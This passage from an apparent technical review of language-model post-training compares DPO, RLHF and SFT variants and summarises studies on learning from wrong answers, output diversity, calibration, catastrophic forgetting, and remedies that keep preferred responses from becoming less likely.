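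| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO, wrong answers from rejection sampling | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO, wrong answers from a model trained with an LLM judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Then DPO, plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the plausible answers improved on reinforcement learning for all three models, by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.03%, but the averages in its results table, which divide the sum of seven scores by eight, show gains of only 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points. The results show more clearly that the alternatives could be much worse, especially for the 3-billion-parameter model. The plausible answers came from a separate model, so a wrong answer doesn't have to be the target model's own to be useful.

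Strong models can answer a question correctly in every sample, which leaves GRPO with no training signal from that question. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial wrong answers for such questions. Asking the current model to write a wrong solution from scratch worked better on average than either replacing the final answer of a correct solution or making the model continue towards a chosen wrong answer. Replacing only the final answer means sound reasoning gets penalized, which Deng, Ren and colleagues found harmful. A solution written to be wrong is more consistently bad, though it may not contain the mistakes the model would make unprompted.

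A model can even improve by imitating wrong answers. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) used SFT, with no penalty, on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. After training on general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 38.4 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.4 after SFT on reasoning that ended in a right answer. It did slightly worse on general knowledge. Most of the 3-point difference in mathematics came from one small benchmark, but the model scored well above its starting point after either kind of training, so the wrong solutions must have contained much sound reasoning.

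## What happens to the variety of answers and to earlier skills?

Preference-based finetuning usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, but supervised finetuning on narrow data can do so even more. Reinforcement learning tends to damage earlier skills less than supervised finetuning does. Most of the evidence suggests that this is because it trains on fresh samples from the model, not because it penalizes bad answers.

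### How a modest majority becomes near-certainty

The model that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a share $p$ of judges prefers answer A to answer B. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between their rewards is $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, so the optimal model's odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

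*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of an answer that 80% of people prefer, which means odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, so the odds become $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one. If the reference model had no preference, the trained model would give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. The table shows how often it would give answer A in other cases.

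| Judges who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that RLHF would choose one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people had no strong preference. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. If people slightly prefer one word, the claim is true at $\beta = 0.01$ but much less so at 0.1. If judges are exactly split, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two words.

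The paper that introduces Soft Preference Learning (SPL) attributes the loss of variety to the KL penalty. The penalty does preserve some variety, since without it the optimum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. But a single coefficient, $\beta$, controls both the reward for variety and how closely the model stays to the reference, so a $\beta$ small enough to let the model move away from the reference also leaves little reward for variety. SPL gives the variety term its own coefficient, $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a reference model that favors neither answer, if 80% of people prefer one answer, the model gives that answer 80% of the time.

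Whether that is desirable depends on why the judges disagree, which the training loss does not take into account. Amplifying the majority's preference to near-certainty corrects mistakes if some judges clicked carelessly, but it erases the minority's view if the judges hold different values. Slocum and colleagues report a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, much of it thought to be noise.

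These formulas describe the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. But in Slocum and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B, DPO produced stories that kept reusing the same doctor's name, while SPL produced more varied stories. SPL also solved 10% more of the hardest GSM8K problems (grade-school mathematics) when each model had 128 attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

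### Overconfidence

Sharpening also makes a model's probabilities a worse guide to whether it is right. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. Slocum and colleagues took a Mistral-7B model trained with SFT and trained copies of it on UltraFeedback, one with DPO and others with SPL at several values of $\alpha$. They measured the probabilities these models gave to the letters A to D on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA (which asks about common misconceptions).

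DPO made calibration much worse than it was after SFT. Raising the variety coefficient $\alpha$ soon brought the calibration error below that of the SFT model, while accuracy stayed about as high as with DPO. Only $\alpha$ changed between these runs, so this is good evidence that sharpening caused much of the overconfidence.

The test covers the probability of a single letter, not the confidence a model expresses in words. For single letters, a simpler fix is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens each next-token distribution. In longer texts, this quickly produces nonsense because every token is another chance to pick a bad one.

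### Variety at each stage of training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that RLHF reduces variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the 2023 study found that PPO made summaries more alike, both for the same prompt and across prompts, but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

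Developers usually run several stages of finetuning, so a finished model doesn't reveal which stage made its answers alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to find out. They compared three lines of models that all descend from the same base model:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
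- Instruct went through the same three stages, but its SFT data came from more sources and had no reasoning traces.
- RL-Zero consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The study sampled 16 answers for each prompt in 15 tasks and removed any reasoning before the final answer. Its main measure represents each answer's meaning as a vector and averages the distance between pairs of vectors. It also measured variation in wording, logical disagreement, and the effective number of distinct answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage.

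| Model line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | No SFT | No DPO | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety collapsed at SFT in Think and at DPO in Instruct. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had just finished SFT, not from the base model. Variety therefore went from 100% in the base model to 38% after Think's SFT, 62% after Instruct's SFT, 39% after DPO and finally 34%. Instruct's SFT restored some variety, and DPO then removed most of what had been restored. The averages seem to contradict the conclusion about Instruct if its SFT model is compared only with the base model, because it was already 38 points lower and lost only 23 more at DPO.

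DPO sometimes increased variety. On GSM8K it raised Instruct's variety score from 0.105 to 0.141, and it slightly raised Think's on three mathematics and coding tasks. Reinforcement learning then lowered Instruct's GSM8K score to 0.078. A method's effect seems to depend heavily on the model it starts from; Think, for example, had little variety left for DPO to remove.

The wording often stayed varied. In story writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

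Think also differs from Instruct by reasoning before it answers, so Karouzos and colleagues tested Think with its reasoning suppressed. They report that this did not bring variety back, which matches their detailed results for most tasks but not for summarisation. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, suppressing reasoning raised the score after SFT from 0.083 to 0.249, close to the base model's 0.279. The summaries also became much worse, so some of that variety probably came from bad summaries.

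### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

A model that stops making mistakes will also give less varied answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. They attributed the difference to the removal of incorrect answers.

| Task | Share of the loss due to removing bad answers |
|---|---|
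| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | About 17% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 36–43% |
| Coding (MBPP) | 62% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | Over 90% |

The HumanEval figure may overstate variety because it relies on a general measure of meaning. Think's correct solutions were still noticeably alike on a measure of program structure.

Variety among correct answers is useful when a developer samples several times and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting this way over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. The larger gain is hardly a reason to prefer the base model, because Think got 93% of the problems right on a single attempt and the base model got 56%.

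The trade-off is harder in open-ended tasks. In story writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's variety, but a judge model preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but won only about half its comparisons. Its high average in the earlier table may be partly because training changed it less.

### When SFT corrects the variety of answers

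SFT moves the variety of a model's answers towards that of its training data, which can be higher or lower. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divided the model's probability by the probability for people, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and below 1 means too much.

For example, if 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people choose the four options of a survey question, two randomly chosen people give the same answer 37.5% of the time. If a model gives the most popular option 99% of the time, two of its sampled answers match 98% of the time, about 2.6 times as often.

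They finetuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers from three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. With small datasets, the ratio could first move further from the human level. One Qwen model's ratio started near that level, rose to 2.22 on one survey, and then came back down.

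With human-written programs for coding problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were too varied, and both Gemma models were not varied enough. SFT moved all four ratios closer to 1.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching chances is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. For instance, a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. SFT minimises this forward KL, so a model that fits the data well enough must reproduce its variety. This also helps explain Think's collapse, since its data came from only two teachers. The RLHF optimum has no such guarantee, and it remains sharper than the judges' preferences however much data the developer collects.

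### Forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning

Training on one task can also weaken skills the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT on correct demonstrations with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested the language models' older skills on six unrelated benchmarks.

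Any method forgets less if it learns less, so the study compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved across dozens of models trained with different settings. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing much more of the old skills, most strikingly in mathematics.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, then tested it on the other tasks and on mathematics and two safety benchmarks. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

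The table shows the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
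| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

### Why mode-seeking seems to predict the opposite

RLHF minimises reverse KL, which penalises a model less for missing some likely outputs than the forward KL used in SFT. One might therefore expect a model to lose old skills under reinforcement learning and keep them under SFT.

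To find the flaw in this reasoning, Chen and colleagues ran a simulation in which one bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, the usual intuition held. By the time it had learned 90% of the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one of which already covered the old knowledge. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the other almost untouched. Forward KL also took probability from the old curve, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-curve case, since it already has many separate skills. When the new task was much further away, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

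The comparison depends on the training data. The samples for forward KL came only from the new task, so nothing in them favored keeping the old curve. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar mixture that such training eventually reduces the old component's probability to zero. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the old component, the optimum keeps a share $\lambda$ for it. SFT causes forgetting in these models because the data contains no old examples, so a developer can reduce forgetting by adding some.

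The picture of curves is also only a loose analogy, because forgetting in real models mostly affects answers to other prompts, which the new data change only through shared parameters.

### Fresh samples or penalties?

Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods to test fresh samples and penalties separately on the chemistry questions. One was SimPO, which is related to DPO but needs no reference model.

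| Method | Fresh samples from the model? | Explicit penalty? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Little |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Little |
| SimPO, with wrong answers from another model | No | Yes | Much |
| SFT | No | No | Much |

Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy data, rather than negative gradients, protects earlier skills. They report that Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had instead credited learning from negative examples.

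The REINFORCE results in *Retaining by Doing* also support this. The rewards were again 1 and 0 with no baseline, so wrong answers received no explicit penalty. REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO, which could by itself explain some of the low forgetting. But when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on Countdown, REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and showed no forgetting, while SFT lost 29.2 points on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty and found a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in every case except Llama models trained on IFEval.

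The two on-policy methods behave alike, which is unsurprising because a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The experiments show that a model can keep old skills without an explicit penalty, but they don't rule out that penalties help. Shenfeld and colleagues' four-way test also covers only one task and one small model, and its offline penalties applied to another model's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues' variants of SFT add evidence that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Self-SFT trained a model on its own correct answers, sampled once before training, and still caused severe forgetting. Iterative-SFT drew new samples at the start of each epoch. It matched or beat ordinary SFT's accuracy on the trained task with little or no forgetting, although it never penalised anything. Avoiding forgetting therefore doesn't require sampling at every step. Part of the benefit may come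 from not repeating examples, and new samples from the original model would also have avoided that repetition.

### Does distance from the starting model explain forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training forgets less because it changes the model less. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X in 30% of attempts and by method Y in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. The closest model that always succeeds uses X 75% of the time and Y 25%, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.92. SFT on solutions from an expert who always uses Y trains the model toward a divergence of 2.30.

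They prove that policy gradients with right-or-wrong rewards lead to the closest successful model, but only under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, and if each round fits the filtered samples almost exactly. With small steps on independent logits, the logit of X would instead rise three times as fast as that of Y, so X's share would grow beyond 75%. Even a model that used only X would have a divergence of just 1.20, so reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied while keeping it fairly close to the original.

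To test the link between KL divergence and forgetting, researchers took a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and trained it to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could be right in many ways. The KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted how much the network forgot about clothes with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. In the language models, the $R^2$ for KL was 0.71.

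When SFT used the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted, it forgot even less than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier skills. So SFT doesn't have to forget more, because forgetting depends on how far the training examples pull the model from where it started.

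Self-SFT, which trains a model on its own correct samples, does not fit this account well. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that these samples come from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model, so training on them should change the model little. Yet when Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its KL divergence from the original reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO. This is probably because the model trained twice on a few fixed samples per question and learned those samples rather than the distribution they came from.

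Chen and colleagues also found a weaker relation between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. In the same MMLU experiment, SFT on the larger model's answers moved the 1-billion-parameter model further than Self-SFT did but caused less forgetting. The scale of KL varies greatly between tasks. GRPO reached a divergence of 70.6 on Countdown with no forgetting. Self-SFT of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU reached a divergence of only 3.0, with a 14-point drop.

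One possible explanation is that both papers measure KL on prompts from the new task, while forgetting occurs on other prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that KL on the old task limits how far that task's average reward can fall. KL on the new task is a good substitute only if the tasks are similar. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation and financial charts, and found substantial forgetting under both reinforcement learning and SFT. GRPO's usual KL penalty, which applies to the current task, did not prevent this forgetting and slowed new learning.

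Larger models may tolerate more change. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as finetuning on GSM8K increased KL, but they fell less in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues found no advantage for larger models when they ran SFT on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They compared the models at equal accuracy on the new task rather than at equal KL, so both findings could be right.

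### Learning rate and amount of training

How hard a developer trains a model can matter more than the choice of method. Chen and colleagues found that Self-SFT forgot less at a tenth of the learning rate, but it learned the new task less well, even after ten epochs instead of two.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found no such drawback when they distilled a larger teacher model into a small student. They separately varied the source of the training text, the direction of the KL loss, and the learning rate. In their main experiments, they distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning.

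At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the student or the teacher had written the training text. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting and reached about the same accuracy on the new task. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's text in nearly every comparison.

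This is strong evidence that on-policy text doesn't protect old skills by itself, but it doesn't overturn the results for reinforcement learning. In distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities whichever model wrote the text, so using the student's own samples changes the contexts it learns from but not the target. In reinforcement learning, the samples also determine the target, because training can only make outputs the model already produces more or less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried several learning rates for each method, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain their whole result.

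## Can the preferred answer's probability be protected, and does that help?

Several methods keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, often through a small change to the DPO loss. They improve the model's answers most clearly in training runs where ordinary DPO had done serious damage. Where DPO was already working, the gains are mostly small, and too much protection makes the answers worse.

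In the formulas below, $\Delta_c = \ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_c)$ is the change in the chosen response's log-likelihood relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_r$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The margin $m$ in the DPO loss is $\Delta_c - \Delta_r$.

### How hard should training push each response?

The earlier equations for the two likelihoods show what a remedy has to change. With $\rho$ for the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, they become

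$$\frac{d\ell_c}{dt} = \|g_c\|\big(d_c\|g_c\| - \rho\, d_r\|g_r\|\big), \qquad \frac{d\ell_r}{dt} = \|g_r\|\big(\rho\, d_c\|g_c\| - d_r\|g_r\|\big)$$

Suppose $\rho$ is positive, as it usually is in finetuning. The chosen response doesn't fall if the first bracket is zero or more, and the rejected response doesn't rise if the second is zero or less. Both conditions hold when

$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{d_c\,\|g_c\|}{d_r\,\|g_r\|} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}$$

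Chen and colleagues, who derived this condition, call the interval the disentanglement band. Below the band both responses become less likely, and above it both become more likely. The band runs from 0.5 to 2 if the cosine is 0.5, but only from 0.9 to 1.11 if the cosine is 0.9.

DPO gives the two responses equal weights, so its position relative to the band depends only on the sizes of the gradients. In the earlier invented example where both responses fell, the squared norms were 4 and 9 and the dot product was 5. The cosine is therefore 0.83, and the ratio of the norms is 0.67, which is below the band.

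Reward calibration, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, moves the ratio to 1, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. It multiplies the gradient of the chosen log-likelihood by

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{d_r\,\|g_r\|}{d_c\,\|g_c\|}}$$

and divides that of the rejected log-likelihood by the same number. In the example, $c$ is about 1.22. The chosen response's rate of change goes from −1 to +0.82, and the rejected response's goes from −4 to −1.22. The margin still grows, but at a rate of 2.04 instead of 3.

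Measuring the whole model's gradients for every pair would take a lot of computation, so the method uses only those of the output layer (or the last trainable adapter) and smooths the estimates over time. With this method, training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours instead of 11.

The band has the same limits as the equations behind it, and common optimisers also rescale gradients before applying them. Still, the band predicted the direction of drift fairly well. DPO runs on Pythia-2.8B often fell below it while both likelihoods declined, and calibrated runs mostly stayed inside it after a short initial period.

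### Adding an SFT term

The simplest remedy adds some SFT on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) - \lambda\, \ell_\theta(y_c)$$

Adding a supervised loss term on the chosen response, with weight $\lambda$, raises the total weight on that response from $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ to $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \lambda$ and leaves the penalty on the rejected response unchanged. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron used such a term.

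The balance shifts during training because the DPO weights shrink as the margin grows, while $\lambda$ stays fixed. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the chosen response starts with twice the weight of the rejected one and has about five times the weight once the margin reaches 20. The ratio of the two weights can therefore rise above the band. Chen and colleagues saw this with CPO, which combines an SFT term with a reference-free, DPO-like loss. Its gradients had a fairly low cosine similarity, so the band was wide, but the ratio was often at or above the band's upper edge and both likelihoods rose.

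DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, switches the extra push on only when it is needed:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_c)\big]\Big)$$

When the chosen response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model, the last term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. If the chosen response falls below that level, its weight becomes $1 + \lambda$ times that of the rejected response. This ratio doesn't grow with the margin, as it would with a plain SFT term.

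### Setting a target

IPO sets a target for the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\tau m - \frac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

IPO's loss is lowest when $m = 1/(2\tau)$, so with $\tau = 0.1$ the target margin is 5. Beyond that point the gradient reverses. But IPO gives the two responses equal weights, just as DPO does, so it does not move a pair into the band. It can limit the fall in the chosen response's probability only by stopping sooner.

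Cal-DPO pulls the implicit reward, $\beta\Delta$, towards a fixed level. Giving the chosen response's reward its own target directly opposes a fall in that response's probability. If only the difference between the two responses' rewards had a target, both probabilities could still fall together.

### Weakening the penalty

A trainer can also reduce the downward push. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected term by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

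$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_c - f\, \Delta_r]\big)$$

The chosen response then has $1/f$ times the weight of the rejected one. They prove that, compared with a DPO step from the same model, one such step changes the chosen log-likelihood by an extra amount proportional to

$$(1 - f)\,\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$$

and changes a smoothed measure of the margin in proportion to

$$(1 - f)\,\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

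Weakening the penalty helps the chosen response's probability whenever the gradients overlap, but it usually reduces the margin between the two responses. On the UltraFeedback test set, with a Llama 3-8B model that had been through SFT, it helped the chosen response for 71% of pairs and reduced the margin for 82%.

Setting $f$ above 1 instead strengthens the penalty. Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

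DPO-Shift weakens every penalty by the same factor, although squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* replaces the constant with a gate that depends on the rejected response's current probability:

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

In the sequence-level version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. With the defaults $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the gate is 0.99 when that mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. So the penalty stays almost at full strength until the response becomes unlikely, then nearly disappears. A token-level version sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, to catch responses with a few very unlikely tokens. With its default settings, the gate never drops below 0.44.

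The gate also affects how much weight each pair gets, because it sits inside the sigmoid. Once the rejected response's probability has fallen, a small $g$ reduces the margin used in the loss, so the pair keeps more of its weight and the loss continues to push the chosen response's probability up.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, also adjust the penalty as training proceeds, but they base it on a target margin. If $R_c = \beta\Delta_c$ and $R_r = \beta\Delta_r$ are the implicit rewards, the penalty is multiplied by

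$$\frac{R_c - \delta\,(|y_c| + |y_r|)}{R_r}$$

limited to between 0 and 1. Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\delta$ is 0.1, so longer pairs need a larger margin. While a pair is short of its target, the penalty is as strong as in DPO. It weakens after the pair passes the target. In practice they kept the multiplier between 0.3 and 0.95.

### Changing the distance from the reference model

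DPO derives its loss from an objective with a KL penalty. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, study what happens when other f-divergences replace KL. An f-divergence averages a function $f(t)$ over responses, where $t$ is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. KL is the case $f(t) = t \log t$.

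Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty for diverging from the reference model covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, which is very likely, then every response in the dataset ends up with at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the value that minimises $f$. For KL, $c$ is $1/e$, so at that problem's optimum even a chosen response loses at least 63% of its reference probability.

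They therefore recommend functions whose minimum is at 1 or above, and test $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_c\, e^{-\Delta_c} - \Delta_r\, e^{-\Delta_r}\big]\Big)$$

A minimum at 1 removes the forced drop, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen response stays as likely as it was. Pipano and colleagues prove only that their condition is necessary. In their experiments, the chosen responses still became less likely, though by much less than under DPO.

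They describe SquaredPO as DPO with a $\beta$ that increases as a response becomes less likely, so a chosen response is pushed up harder as its probability falls. A rejected response is also pushed down harder as its probability falls, so this can't fully explain why the chosen response is protected. The loss also levels off much sooner than DPO's. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value they used for DPO, a rejected response that has fallen to 0.25% of its reference probability contributes 24 to the number inside the sigmoid, compared with 0.06 in DPO. At 24, the gradient is close to zero unless the chosen response has also become much less likely. Much of the protection may come from the gradient shrinking this early.

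### Changing the preparation or the optimiser

Two remedies leave the DPO loss as it is. Ren and Sutherland change the SFT stage before it. Their "extended" SFT trains on both responses in every pair, including the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r)$$

Teaching the model the rejected responses before DPO makes them likely, which should weaken the squeezing when DPO later penalises them. In the experiments, DPO then lowered the likelihood of other responses more slowly and raised that of the most likely tokens more slowly.

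Sharpness-aware training changes the optimiser. Before each update, it takes a small trial step in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small changes in the parameters don't raise the loss much. Luo and colleagues take the trial step only in the output layer's parameters, $W$:

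$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\left(W + \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\|\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\|},\ \theta_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

In the curvature analysis, the trial step changes the error's growth factor for a penalty from about $1 + \eta\lambda$ to about $1 + \eta(\lambda - \kappa\lambda^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature and $\kappa$ grows with the size of the trial step $\epsilon$. The trial step therefore dampens growth most in the most curved directions. The method adds only 2–3% to training time.

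### The remedies side by side

*Gradient-Gated DPO* compares several of these methods on Pythia-410M, with 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table gives changes in log-likelihood relative to the SFT model.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
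| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with a sequence-level gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| DPO with a token-level gate | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |
| Cal-DPO with a token-level gate | +7.22 | +1.61 | −2.06 |

A log-probability change of −11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. The gates turn this drop into a small gain, but so does Cal-DPO alone, and IPO removes more than 90% of the drop. Most methods that protect the chosen response also end with a margin of 7 to 9, compared with more than 14 for DPO. The comparison includes no DPO run stopped at a similar margin, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from less training against the rejected response.

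A model should give unrelated responses a low probability, so a fall in that probability matters only as a sign that probability is becoming concentrated on a few outputs. In the DPO run, the log-likelihood of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85.

DPO reduced the likelihood of chosen responses much less in some other models. With LLaMA-7B, that likelihood barely changed on Anthropic-HH (−0.06) and rose on UltraFeedback (+1.13). With Qwen1.5-7B, it fell by 6.24 on Anthropic-HH, so using a larger model doesn't necessarily prevent the drop. The gate produced gains in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

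Ren and Sutherland compared models given the same amount of DPO after either ordinary or extended SFT, using two other language models to judge which answers were better. The result for extended SFT appears contradictory.

| Epochs of DPO | Extended SFT preferred by ChatGPT | Extended SFT preferred by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

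The extended model was slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect after training on rejected answers, but better afterward. On Pythia-410M, however, extended SFT did not protect the chosen responses, whose log-probability fell by 12.20 with it and 11.90 without it.

Both results can be right. Ren and Sutherland claimed weaker squeezing, not a more likely chosen response, and the fall in unrelated responses did shrink from 27.55 to 20.27. (The paper's figure for the fall in rejected responses, 23.26, implies a margin of 11.06 instead of 8.86, so one of its numbers for this method must be wrong.) If both results are right, a model's answers can improve while its chosen responses remain just as unlikely. The extended model may instead have simply benefited from seeing twice as many responses during SFT.

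### Do protected models give better answers?

The next table sets DPO against several remedies on tests of what the models actually produce. Higher is better throughout.

| Remedy | Model and test | DPO | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware training | Pythia-2.8B, win rate against chosen responses, HH | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Sharpness-aware training | Pythia-2.8B, win rate against chosen responses, TL;DR | 34.8% | 36.6% |
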